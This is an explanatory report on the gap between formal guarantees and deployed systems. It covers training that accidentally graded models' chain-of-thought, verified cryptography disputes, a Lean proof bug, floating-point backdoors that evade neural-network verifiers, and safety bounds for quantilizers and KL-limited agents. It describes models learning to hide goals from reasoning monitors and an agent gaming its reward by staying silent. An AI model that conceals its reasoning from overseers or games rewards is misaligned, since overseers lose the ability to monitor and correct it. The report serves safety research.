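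Similar errors have affected production models. In an April 2026 risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had given reward code access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning (RL) episodes. These episodes involved office tasks, computer use through a graphical interface, and a small set of science and engineering tasks. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic does not know whether the error significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons.

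Simple checks could have caught this, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. For example, a person could read the exact input to the reward code in 100 random episodes. If 8% of episodes are faulty, the chance that all 100 look normal is about 0.02%. But an earlier, separate error in Opus 4.6 affected fewer than 0.01% of samples, which an audit of 100 would miss at least 99% of the time. For rare errors, Redwood Research suggests changing only the reasoning in many episodes and checking automatically whether the reward changes. This is the fifth step of the search, with the reasoning in place of the secret key. Redwood Research estimates that a fairly reliable process would take a couple of person-weeks to set up.

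Even a perfect check of the reward code would cover only one of the ways training can shape the reasoning. Anthropic also reports that it chose some training transcripts using filters that could read the reasoning. Early in training, Mythos Preview learned from transcripts of earlier models. Those models had learned from still earlier ones, some of which had incentives to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Redwood Research adds that rewarding good final answers can change the reasoning too, because habits carry over from answers to reasoning. A theorem that assumes "no training pressure on reasoning" should specify which of these influences it excludes, because hiding the reasoning from graders does not exclude the others.

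### How far the comparison with side channels goes

The most useful similarity is that repetition can make a tiny effect matter. Kocher needed only 250 timings to pick out a step that contributed less than 1% of the variance, and a large training run contains far more episodes. This makes it hard to show that an exposure was harmless. For example, an automated scan of OpenAI's past training runs found that some graders had seen the models' reasoning, including in 1.5% of the relevant episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found no measurable effect on the graders' scores, and its measure of how easily a monitor can read the models' reasoning stayed fairly constant.

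Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* judged this moderately strong evidence that the exposure did little damage, but described a case that the evidence does not exclude. Suppose the model mentioned a misaligned goal in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and the grader lowered its score only then. That would be 15 in a million episodes overall, too few to show up in average scores, but the model might still learn to stop mentioning the goal. The reviewer estimated about a 3% chance that the exposure had suppressed anything of this kind. The designers of TLS 1.1 also judged a remaining effect too small to matter, though they had much less evidence.

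Unlike cryptographers, who want to close a side channel because it reveals a secret to an attacker, developers who monitor reasoning want it to reveal the model's plans, including those that its final answer would not show. The penalty in Google's run worked like a countermeasure against the developers' own monitoring. A full test should therefore check that the reward stays the same when the reasoning changes, and also that the reasoning changes when the model's plans do. The second check is much harder because nobody can set a model's plans the way an engineer sets a cryptographic key.

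A side channel also does no damage until someone exploits it, so restricting access to a machine can be a reasonable defence. Training can cause damage without an attacker, because gradient descent will reinforce silence about shortcuts if the grader penalises mentioning them. The answer to "who could influence this?" in the fourth step of the search therefore always includes the training process.

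The repairs also differ. After fixing a timing leak, the owner can replace the key, so anything an attacker learned about the old one is useless for future messages. Correcting the reward code does not undo what the model has already learned, and later models trained on its transcripts can pick up the same habit. To restore the assumption, developers would have to return to a version of the model from before the error and remove the affected transcripts from later training data.

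## Checking whether a proof reaches the running code

The KyberSlash timing leak arose from how some compilers translated a division in the source code. Even a correct proof about the source code could have missed it, because source code doesn't specify how long a division takes to run.

Formal verification means proving that a program meets a specification, which is a formal statement of what the program must do. For example, a specification might state that a function returns the numbers given by a formula in a published standard. Programs called proof assistants, such as Lean, Rocq and F*, check every step of the proof.

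The verification boundary is the line between code with machine-checked proofs and code that people trust without them. Red Sky Alliance's *When Computer-Proven Security Leaves Room for Doubt* explains that every project has such a line, because proving everything from the silicon upward would be impractical for most of them. The trusted base is everything that must be right for the guarantee to hold but has no proof of its own. It usually includes the specification, the proof assistant, and any unproved code that the program uses.

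### From the standard to the chip

There are several steps between a published standard and a running machine, and each has to be either proved or taken on trust. The phrase "verified code" can suggest that a single proof covers them all.

| Step | What people trust if there is no proof | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Published standard to specification | The people who wrote and reviewed the specification | Someone copies a formula wrongly |
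| Specification to source code | The programmers and their tests | The code gives wrong results on rare inputs |
| Source code to the model in the proof | The translation tool | The model behaves differently from the program |
| Source code to machine code | The compiler | The instructions are wrong, or they leak a secret |
| Machine code to chip | The model of the processor | A real instruction behaves differently or takes longer |

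A proof can never fully replace trust at the first step, because the standard is written for people. Even where a proof covers the second step, readers still have to trust the proof assistant and the settings it ran with.

Proof assistants usually can't process ordinary programming languages, so programs are first translated into a model. The tool hax, for example, translates Rust programs into F* in 35 phases, and the proof is about the translation. Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Facade*, found three kinds of gap in this process: some phases distort the meaning of the program, some operations enter the model without any statement of what they return, and programmers can insert claims that nobody has proved. Kobeissi demonstrated these gaps with five attacks on standard algorithms. In each one, the Rust code compiles, passes its functional tests and translates without a warning, but contains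 a security flaw.

One way to remove the compiler from the trusted base is to prove it correct. CompCert, a C compiler with a proof in Rocq, is the best-known example, and *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) lists it among the first major successes of large-scale verification. The developers of seL4, an operating system kernel with a proof for its C code, instead compile with the common compiler GCC and then prove that the resulting machine code matches the C code. They do this because, according to Colias Group's *binary verification* (2025), CompCert produces slower programs than GCC, and its proofs use a different logic and a different formal account of C from seL4's.

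Neither method automatically protects against timing attacks, because a correct compiler usually has to preserve only a program's results. Suppose a program must choose a or b according to a secret bit. To avoid a branch, the programmer computes

a ⊕ (m & (a ⊕ b)),

where & multiplies two strings bit by bit, and m is all zeros if the secret bit is 0 and all ones if it is 1. The machine then does the same work in both cases. But the result is the same as for "take b if the bit is 1, otherwise take a", so a compiler may replace the formula with a branch, and the running time can then reveal the bit. Bhargavan (2026), in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, calls this a systematic problem for cryptographic libraries. Bhargavan is chief research scientist at Cryspen, a company that sells verified cryptography, and states that Cryspen limits the problem through careful coding but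 does not prove that the compiled program resists side channels.

Developers can instead test the compiled program for timing differences. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes a process in which AI agents write security software and a prover checks it. The proofs do not cover constant running time, so the process includes separate tests for it. Verified Garbage (2026), an experimental library written entirely by language models, avoids compilers for its algorithms by using assembly code, which corresponds almost directly to machine instructions. It includes Lean proofs that each algorithm is correct and runs in constant time. Those proofs use models of six processor families, so the timing result holds on a real chip only if the chip matches its model.

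### The libcrux dispute

In February 2026 a public dispute began over libcrux, Cryspen's partly verified Rust cryptography library. Kobeissi, of the auditing firm Symbolic Software, published several vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, hpke-rs. By June, Kobeissi's *Verification Theatre* (2026) documented thirteen vulnerabilities, nine in unverified code and four in specifications or proofs.

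Several of the nine resemble older failures. The 32-bit message counter in hpke-rs returns to zero after about 4.3 billion messages, so the library repeats a number that must never repeat under one key. An attacker can then recover messages if they were encrypted with one of the supported ciphers, as in the Wi-Fi attack. By default, a Rust program compiled for testing stops when a counter overflows, but one compiled for release continues, so tests would not have shown this behaviour. Another bug, a missing check, let an attacker send a public key that forces the shared secret to zero, much as in the Bluetooth attack. A third bug, a byte-order mistake that appeared only on some platforms, caused real decryption failures in the post-quantum part of the messaging app Signal.

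Bhargavan replied on 12 February that bugs in verified libraries tend to appear in the unverified parts, such as wrappers and platform-specific code. The main evidence came from HACL*, an older library that Firefox and Linux use. Its 245,000 lines of verified source generate 135,000 lines of C and assembly, which come with 1,800 lines of unverified connecting code. Over nine years, the developers twice found errors in the specifications. More often, users found bugs in the connecting code, which is about 1% of the running code.

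The reply also stated that "no bugs have been found in the verified code" of libcrux, and invited people to look for them. Symbolic Software found three errors, which it described in *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* ("CE Labs" is Cryspen). All three concern ML-KEM, the standardised version of Kyber.

The first is a rounding error. To save space, ML-KEM compresses numbers between 0 and 3,328 to d bits and later expands them again. The standard expands a value y to

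⌊(3329 × y + 2ᵈ⁻¹) / 2ᵈ⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. Adding half the divisor before rounding down gives the nearest whole number. Compression divides by 3,329, so there the right number to add is 1,664. The author of the specification used 1,664 for expansion as well. With d = 1, a zero then expands to 832 instead of 0. Symbolic Software states that the specification disagrees with the standard on every input at all five values of d in use. This is true for four of them, but at d = 11 the two formulas disagree on 640 of the 2,048 inputs.

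The second error is that the specification of encryption omits a step, so it adds polynomials written in two incompatible forms. The third is in a proof, which falsely states that certain 12-bit numbers always fit into a single bit. A programmer had copied that statement from the proof for 1-bit numbers.

The Rust code was correct in all three places, so no valid proof could have shown that it matched the faulty specification. Checking the proofs in F*, the proof assistant, would have exposed the errors, but the build settings set F* to accept the relevant proofs without checking them. For the false statement, Symbolic Software found no script in the repository that turned on the full check.

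These findings contradict three claims in Bhargavan's reply:

- "No bugs have been found in the verified code" remains true of the Rust code in these three cases, but not of the specifications and proofs that were the reason for calling it verified.
- Bhargavan wrote that the repository carefully documents what Cryspen has proved. Its status file listed the module with the false statement as fully verified, while a comment in the module itself said that it was not.
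- Bhargavan wrote that every change must pass verification of all the code before Cryspen accepts it. The default settings skipped some of the proofs.

The claim that bugs are concentrated outside the verification boundary is better supported, since nine of the thirteen bugs were found there. But the count also depends on where reviewers look, and fewer people read specifications than code. *Verification Theatre* reports the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library, where better documentation and regularly run proofs made the failures easier to manage.

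The two specification errors in HACL* are more worrying than those in libcrux. Bhargavan writes that the developers had to change the code as well as the proofs, which suggests that the code had been verified against a wrong specification. Proof checking can't catch that kind of error, so someone has to compare the specification with the standard or run it on published examples with known answers.

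### How far proofs reached in autumn 2026

*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, November 2026) extended proofs of a protocol's security down to machine code. The team, from Google DeepMind and Google, used AI agents to verify parts of libsignal, the reference implementation of the protocol behind Signal. The proofs cover the handshake that starts a one-to-one chat and the mechanism that keeps changing its keys. They show, among other things, that old messages stay secret if a key leaks later, and that a chat can recover after an attacker has stolen its current keys.

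The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean, which rest on about 26,000 trusted lines. About 18,000 of the trusted lines contain specifications and definitions, and about 8,000 describe how the processor's instructions behave, according to the anoni.net community's news report on the proofs (2026). A commenter on Schneier's post *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (2026) asked who would read six million lines, and estimated that a paperback has about 10,000. By that measure the proofs would fill 650 paperbacks, but people only have to read the trusted lines, which would fill fewer than three. Lean's kernel, a small core program, checks each step of the proofs.

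The researchers also tested the specifications by reintroducing two previously fixed bugs into a copy of the code. For each bug, the agents proved that the altered program violated a security theorem. A specification that is too weak would accept faulty code, so this is useful evidence, but two bugs are a small sample.

EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the theorems cover one small command-line program linked with libsignal, not the whole library. The researchers compiled it for Linux on 64-bit ARM processors. The proof starts from the compiler's output, so nobody has to trust the compiler for that program. But the Signal apps that people use on Android, iOS and desktop computers contain different machine code. Their users still have to trust the compiler until someone repeats the proof on the code that Signal ships.

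The proofs also assume that the underlying cryptographic functions meet their specifications. The byte-order bug in libcrux affected Signal in this layer, so a similar bug could break a chat without contradicting the new theorems. Some of the theorems treat encryption as perfect, and only these cover an attacker with a quantum computer. The others allow for imperfect encryption but consider only conventional computers and depend on assumptions about the cryptography. If the weaknesses disclosed in December 2026 undermine those assumptions, the proofs will still be correct but will guarantee less.

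In October 2026 Anthropic and the company Theorem proved a much simpler property about much more software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes proofs about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The project started from fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library huge numbers of random inputs to see whether it crashes. A fuzz test can try only billions of the roughly 2⁵⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs of up to 64 MB. Claude wrote proofs that the fuzz tests exit normally on every permitted input.

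EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the limits of these guarantees. The table compares the two projects.

| | AlphaProof Code | Anthropic and Theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Code | One test program linked with libsignal | Test programs for 239 entry points in 123 libraries |
| Processor in the model | 64-bit ARM | RISC-V |
| Property | Secrecy, authentication and recovery in one-to-one chats | No crash, memory error or failed assertion |
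| Left out | Key generation, cryptographic functions, side channels, group chats, people with several devices | Inputs of 64 MB or more, programs with several threads, whether the results are correct |

The no-crash property is worth having because attackers often take over machines through memory errors, but a library that does nothing and returns an empty answer would also satisfy it. Most servers, laptops and phones don't use RISC-V, so they run different machine code compiled from the same source. Claude also repaired bugs in some libraries before proving anything about them, so those proofs don't cover older copies that people still have installed.

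### A bug in Lean

People who rely on a proof also rely on the proof assistant that checks it. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, September 2026) describes a bug that let Lean accept a nonsensical proof of the theorem. The security firm Trail of Bits, where Ilunga works, found the bug while using GPT-5.6 to review code.

Lean can evaluate an expression in two ways. The kernel follows the logical definitions step by step. A faster option, native_decide, compiles the expression, runs it and accepts the result as an axiom. The two disagreed about a function that extracts part of a string. For one byte at an extremely large position, the logical definition gives an empty string, but the compiled code returned the whole original string. Lean could therefore prove that an empty string equals a non-empty one, and from that contradiction it could prove any statement.

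The bug was in every stable version up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers fixed it completely within five days. It did not affect the kernel, so proofs that use only Lean's standard axioms remain valid. Proofs that use native_decide were at risk, because this option adds the compiler to the trusted base. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, and native_decide adds an entry to that list. The AlphaProof Code proofs had to pass the kernel, but a reader should still check the list, because the kernel accepts whatever follows from the axioms it receives.

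### Neural networks and rounding

Neural network verifiers usually prove statements about a network that calculates with exact real numbers. The deployed network uses floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of binary digits and round off the rest. In the common 32-bit format, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 0 when computed from left to right, because 2²⁴ + 1 needs one digit too many. Doing the subtraction first, or using 64 bits, gives 1. Rounding can break even simple properties. The function x / (1 + |x|), which some networks use, never decreases as x grows, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) shows that its 32-bit version sometimes decreases.

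Jia and Rinard (2020) turned this into an attack in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*. They searched for pairs of images that contradicted a verifier's claims about an existing network, and built networks that made another verifier give wrong results. In 2021 Zombori and colleagues exploited rounding in a verifier's calculations. Verifiers have since become more careful about their own rounding, but this does not solve the problem of rounding in the network.

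Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, showed how far the two can diverge by building networks with a hidden backdoor triggered by the machine rather than the input. A sum like the one above can reveal the precision or order of the operations, and the network changes its answers accordingly. Every verifier they tested failed to detect this. Calculating the proof with perfect precision would not help, because the network has no backdoor when computed exactly. When many processors share the work, the order of operations can also vary between runs, so the same weights can give different answers on the same machine.

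These networks were sabotaged, and an assessor also needs to know what happens to ordinary ones. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a certifier that is itself formally verified and calculates with exact fractions. It certifies an image when

margin > L × ε,

where the margin is the lead of the top score over another class, ε is the certified radius, and L limits how fast this lead can change. L is usually an overestimate, so it seemed possible that the safety margin would absorb the rounding.

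A proof does not always hold for the running code. For all three networks he tested, Murray found certified images with a nearby image that the network classified differently. At 32 bits, the distances were only between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002, while the standard radii for these networks were between 0.141 and 0.3. A search at the standard radii found no false certificates for ordinary test images. The exact certificates were therefore good enough in practice for these networks, but only because the rounding errors happened to be small, and the certifier never checks how large they are.

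An attacker who controls the weights can make rounding errors large. Murray added a million to every value in the last hidden layer of a network that recognises handwritten digits, and changed the output layer to subtract the effect. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing. But near a million, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are 1/16 apart, so rounding erases fine differences before the subtraction. The network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images at radius 0.3. At least 24 of those certificates were false. For a similar network trained on small colour photographs, at least 370 certificates, or 7.9%, were false.

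Murray's repair adds an allowance for rounding to the right-hand side of the inequality. The allowance covers every image within the radius, so the check also catches the sabotaged networks. Most of the networks he tried lose few certificates, and the check still takes milliseconds. Murray proved the method in Rocq, but a separate, unverified Python program issues the certificates. The new method corrects the older certifier's wrong assumption about arithmetic, but its users have to trust that program, whereas the older certifier was itself verified.

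Serving a model at lower precision makes the rounding problem worse. The 16-bit format in Murray's tests rounds about 8,000 times more coarsely than the 32-bit one, and the distances at which he found false certificates grew roughly in proportion, to between 0.0004 and 0.009. The largest of these distances is only about a sixteenth of the smallest standard radius. Operators often go further and store the weights in eight or four bits. This produces a different network with its own margins and L, so a certificate for the original weights does not apply to it. The operator has to certify the compressed network in the arithmetic it will use.

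Randomised smoothing has an advantage here because its theorem holds for any network f. If the votes come from the compressed network, any rounding inside it is part of f, and the certificate covers it, but votes from the 32-bit network don't certify the compressed one. Rounding can still affect the noise and the count, which the corrected procedure from 2022 addresses.

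## Assessing guarantees for agents with a restricted choice rule

An agent that always takes the action with the highest predicted value will cause a disaster whenever its predictions rate a disastrous action too highly. Several theorems bound this risk for agents that follow a more restricted choice rule. The largest gaps between the guarantee and the deployed system appear when developers replace the theorem's rule with one that is easier to run.

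### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the simplest of these rules, the quantilizer, in a 2016 paper. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, a source of actions that people already trust, such as a record of what human experts do. It ranks these actions by predicted value and picks one at random from the top fraction q, keeping their relative probabilities from the base distribution. With q = 1 it imitates the base distribution, and as q shrinks it approaches an ordinary maximiser.

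Let γ(a) be the probability that the base takes action a, Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer takes it, and c(a) the harm it does, which is never negative. The quantilizer drops the lower-ranked actions and scales up the rest by 1/q, so

Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q for every action a.

Multiplying by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

expected harm under Q ≤ (1/q) × expected harm under γ.

The bound applies to catastrophes if c is 1 for catastrophic actions and 0 for all others. If the base causes a catastrophe with probability 10⁻⁶ and q = 0.01, the quantilizer causes one with probability at most 10⁻⁴. The probability reaches this limit if the catastrophic actions have the highest predicted values. The proof does not depend on the quality of the predictions, so the bound holds however wrong they are.

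The proof requires that harm is never negative. Carey (2019) applied this requirement to errors in the predicted value in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* and showed that the guarantee survives if predictions overrate actions by any amount, as long as they underrate them by only a limited amount. If errors can be unlimited in both directions, only plain imitation of the base has a guarantee, because the actions the quantilizer drops may have had large benefits that offset the base's harms.

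The bound also covers only one decision. Suppose a harm requires three decisions, and the agent quantilizes each separately with q = 0.01. The factor is then 100³, or a million, so a base probability of 10⁻⁶ gives a bound of 1. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, mentions that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. An agent that chooses a whole plan at once keeps the factor of 100, but it must generate and rank whole plans. An assessor's table should therefore state whether an "action" is a word, a message or a week of work.

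### Two substitutes for a quantilizer

A contributor to *explained simply quantilizers*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, describes how to build a quantilizer from a language model. The developer samples many answers to find the score that marks the top 1%, then keeps sampling until an answer scores higher. A simpler method is to sample n answers and take the best.

Best-of-n has the same kind of guarantee as a quantilizer, though it is not exactly one. The best of n answers can be catastrophic only if at least one of the n is, and the probability of that is at most n times the base probability of a catastrophic answer. With n = 100 and a base probability of 10⁻⁶, the bound is again 10⁻⁴. The same argument works for every action, so expected harm is at most n times the expected harm under the base.

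Developers more often use reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, wrote that all the leading language models of the time came from this kind of training. (This is Michael Cohen, a different researcher from the Cohen of randomised smoothing.) The KL divergence of a policy π from the base is

KL(π‖γ) = Σ π(a) ln(π(a)/γ(a)),

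measured in nats. It is an average, over the actions the policy takes, of the logarithm of the factor by which the policy has changed their probability. A 0.01-quantilizer multiplies the probability of every action it keeps by 100, so its divergence is ln 100, or about 4.6. It would be natural to assume that any other policy within 4.6 nats of the base is about as safe.

To see what a limit of K nats guarantees, let p be the base's probability of catastrophe and s the policy's. Sorting all actions into two groups, catastrophic and other, can only lower the divergence, so

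s ln(s/p) + (1 − s) ln((1 − s)/(1 − p)) ≤ K.

The terms s ln s + (1 − s) ln(1 − s) never fall below −ln 2, and −(1 − s) ln(1 − p) is never negative. This leaves s ln(1/p) − ln 2 ≤ K, or

s ≤ (K + ln 2)/ln(1/p).

With K = ln 100 and p = 10⁻⁶, the bound is 5.30/13.82, or about 0.38. A better proof could hardly lower it, because a policy that causes a catastrophe 38.1% of the time and otherwise behaves like the base has a divergence of 4.6 nats, which is within K. This policy makes a catastrophe 381,000 times as likely, but the logarithm of that factor is only 12.9. Weighted by 0.381, the logarithm contributes 4.9 nats, and the reduced probability of everything else subtracts 0.3.

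| Choice rule | Divergence from the base | Largest factor for any one action | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01-quantilizer | 4.6 nats | 100 | At most 0.0001 |
| Best of 100 samples | At most 3.6 nats | 100 | At most 0.0001 |
| Any policy within 4.6 nats | At most 4.6 nats | No useful limit | At most 0.38 |

The figure of 3.6 comes from *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), which shows that ln n − (n − 1)/n is only an upper bound on the divergence of best-of-n. Other researchers had treated it as the exact value. Someone who knew nothing about the algorithm except this figure could conclude only that the probability of catastrophe is at most 31%. The much better guarantee comes from how best-of-n draws its answers.

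A developer who proves a bound for a quantilizer but deploys a KL-limited policy with the same divergence weakens the guarantee by a factor of about 3,800. Researchers customarily compare policies by plotting reward or win rate against divergence, as Beirami and colleagues describe. These plots would not show the weaker guarantee, because a policy can look excellent on them with no useful limit on rare actions.

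A KL penalty can still give a useful cap under extra conditions. The policy that exactly maximises reward minus β times the divergence has

π(a) proportional to γ(a) e^(r(a)/β),

where r(a) is the reward. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, this policy never multiplies an action's probability by more than e^(1/β). With β = 0.217 the cap is about 100, as for the quantilizer. With β = 0.075 it is about 600,000, and a reward of 1 for catastrophes and 0 for everything else then produces almost exactly the 38% policy. Developers who want to claim a cap should therefore report β and the range of the reward as well as the measured divergence. They would also need evidence that training reached the exact optimum, an idealisation that usually fails the test for idealised parts.

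The cap has no upper limit if the reward has none. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, showed that a KL penalty can fail completely when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning huge errors are not vanishingly rare. Some policies then earn arbitrarily high reward but are no more useful than the base. The reward models Kwa and colleagues measured seemed to have light-tailed errors, so their result is mainly a warning about other sources of reward.

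### When the base is a learned model

The quantilizer's bound is only as reliable as the figure of 10⁻⁶ for the base distribution. *Embedded Agency* (2019) asks where trusted distributions would come from and how to choose the risk level, since a smaller q seems to improve performance until the agent fails, possibly suddenly. Although the base in the theorem might be a careful expert, in practice it will probably be a neural network that imitates experts.

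Training by imitation makes KL(expert‖model) small, but this hardly limits rare mistakes. Suppose the expert never takes some dangerous action and the model takes it once in 1,000 decisions. If the model otherwise matches the expert, the divergence is only 0.001 nats, which would count as very close imitation. But p is then 10⁻³, so the bound for a 0.01-quantilizer rises to 10%. Showing with 95% confidence that p is below 10⁻⁶ would require about three million samples without a catastrophe and a reliable way to recognise catastrophes.

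Training a network to act as the quantilizer avoids drawing many samples for each decision, but it adds another gap. The bound Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q holds for the exact quantilizer, but nobody has proved it for a network that approximates one. Carey trained networks to imitate the highest-scoring recordings of people playing three simulated games. In all three, ordinary reinforcement learning earned a high score in an unintended way, and the trained quantilizers did better by the designer's real standard. But they did somewhat worse than plain imitation in two of the games, including pinball, the only one that met the theorem's conditions. Carey had 380 recorded pinball games, so a network trained on the top 1% would have about four games to learn from.

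Better imitation does not fully solve the problem. Cohen and colleagues proved that a KL limit can fail even when the base is an ideal Bayesian imitator with unlimited computing power. This imitator considers every computable hypothesis about the trusted demonstrator and gives simpler ones more weight. The proof runs as follows:

1. Take any hypothesis about the demonstrator. Build a variant that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event happens, and from then on predicts behaviour that earns nearly the maximum reward.
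2. No past data can distinguish the two, so the variant keeps a fixed share of the original's weight. The share is at least 2^(−Δ), where Δ is the length in bits of the extra code.
3. The agent being trained can wait for the event and then follow the variant. This has a one-off cost in divergence that depends on Δ and not on how long the behaviour continues.

More training data barely helps. Once the simplest unprecedented events have appeared in the data, the simplest remaining one takes slightly more code to describe, but the length of that description grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

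Suppose the extra code takes 1,000 bits. By the theorem, switching then adds at most about 1,440 nats of divergence. Even a limit of 0.01 nats per word allows 10,000 nats over a million words, which is more than enough for the switch. The bound row should therefore give the total divergence over the whole period of use.

Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an openly available language model. The agent played a teacher in a short written conversation, and its reward was an automatic rating of how positive the student's replies sounded. The agent could diverge from the base model by at most 10 or 20 nats per conversation. It learned to say nothing, because a silent student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Most of the divergence came at the start, and continued silence then added almost none. Another language model rated the base model's teaching better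 than that of the 20-nat agents in 89% of comparisons.

With a budget of 10 nats, a policy can do with certainty anything the base does once in 22,000 conversations, and with 20 nats, anything it does once in 485 million. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who stays silent like this, so the model probably overestimated how often people do so. The experiment doesn't confirm the whole theory. The proof, for example, relies on high-reward behaviour being simple to describe because it is optimal, but silence is simple for other reasons.

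The proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible hypothesis assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks a human for help with the remaining probability. If the true demonstrator is among the plausible hypotheses, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does. A KL limit measured from the imitator is therefore at least as strict as one measured from the demonstrator.

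Nobody knows how to compute this imitator efficiently for a large class of hypotheses, and its known performance bound is weak. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), which introduced it, bounds its total divergence from the demonstrator after t steps by a constant times t^(2/3). The average per step goes to zero, but the constant is large. With two possible actions and a prior weight of 1% on the true demonstrator, the bound guarantees an average below one nat only after about 1.5 trillion steps.

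### Pessimistic agents that defer to a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) had earlier applied the same caution to an agent that plans for itself. The agent uses exact Bayesian inference over a large set of world-models. At each step it keeps just enough of the most probable models to cover a share β of its total belief, and looks for the plan with the best worst-case reward across those models. It hands the decision to a trusted mentor if every plan has a worst-case value of zero, or if the mentor seems likely to do much better.

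The theorem concerns any event E that has not happened yet, such as a particular kind of catastrophe. The designers do not need to describe E or even think of it. The theorem states that

Pr[the agent ever causes E for the first time] ≤ (1 − β)/(c × w),

where w is the prior weight of the true world-model. The constant c comes from the proof, which imagines a twin of the true world that is identical until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. c is the twin's weight relative to the true model.

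Until E happens, every observation fits both worlds equally well, so their relative weight never changes. If β is close enough to 1, the twin stays among the models the agent considers. Causing E then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent either does something else or asks the mentor. The agent can fail only if the weight of the true world falls very low by chance, and the bound limits the probability of that.

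The theorem assumes that the true world is in the set of models. Cohen and Hutter can make this plausible by including essentially every computable world, but then nobody can run the agent. They state that the agent is tractable only for very simple sets of models. The theorem also requires that the mentor not cause E, and that E be easy enough to recognise for the set to include the twin.

Realistic values of c and w would require extreme pessimism. Suppose the prior halves a model's weight for each bit of description, and describing E takes 100 bits. Then c = 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹. Cohen and Hutter point out that a long period of watching the mentor could make w quite large, but it would leave c unchanged. Even with w = 1, 1 − β must be about 8 × 10⁻³³ to reduce the probability of failure to 1%. An agent that takes such improbable worlds seriously will probably ask for help with almost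 anything new. Cohen and Hutter prove that the requests eventually become rare and that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor, but they give no rate for either.

An obvious way to approximate this agent with neural networks is to train, say, ten networks to predict what will happen and plan for the worst of their predictions. This might be a sensible precaution, but the proof no longer works, because it requires a twin for every possible catastrophe, and ten networks trained on the same data may all predict that an untried action is safe. Leaving models out of the full set can only make the agent less cautious, since the worst case over fewer models is never worse. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse such ensembles where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that the ensemble covers all the relevant possibilities.

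### Bounding harm with a Bayesian oracle

A Bayesian reasoner can also serve as a guardrail that blocks another agent's dangerous actions. This idea is part of Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI programme, which aims to build systems that estimate probabilities without pursuing goals of their own. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proves two bounds on the harm the guardrail might miss.

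The first bound applies to independent observations from a fixed source. For each proposed action, the guardrail finds the theory with the highest product of its current probability and the probability of harm it predicts. After enough observations, the true probability of harm is no higher than this theory's prediction. The theorem proves only that the required number of observations is finite, so without further assumptions an operator cannot tell whether the system has reached it.

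The second bound also covers changing conditions, which makes it more relevant to an agent whose own actions affect what it sees. The guardrail ranks the theories by probability. It keeps each theory whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. If

α < δ × (prior weight of the true theory),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, the highest harm prediction among the kept theories is never below the true probability of harm. This holds at all times and for all actions.

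Bengio and colleagues tested both guardrails in a small simulated game. The agent repeatedly chooses among ten actions with unknown average rewards, and the game ends in an explosion if any single reward exceeds a threshold. The 1,024 possible settings are equally likely at the start, so a 95% guarantee requires an α below about 0.00005, and the bound is vacuous when α is above about 0.001.

With α close to zero, the second guardrail blocked nearly every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α close to 1, it allowed most actions and the agent died often. At values in between, it performed about as well as averaging the harm predictions of all the theories, a method that has no such guarantee. Even in this tiny world, the guardrail could not both have a meaningful guarantee and let the agent do much.

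The threshold also matters. Even with the true probabilities, a guardrail that blocks only actions with more than a 10% chance of harm could allow 25 actions with exactly a 10% chance each. The probability that none of them causes harm is about 7%.

As with the pessimistic agent, the true theory must have some prior weight. This is easy to arrange in the game, but a theory of the real world would have to be complete and correct. Bengio and colleagues list finding bounds that need only partial theories as an open problem. They also leave open how to turn an ordinary-language description of harm into something with a definite probability. Bengio has proposed training a system to translate such statements into formal variables, with a probability for each possible reading. Until someone specifies that translation, the property row has no deployed counterpart to compare with the theorem.

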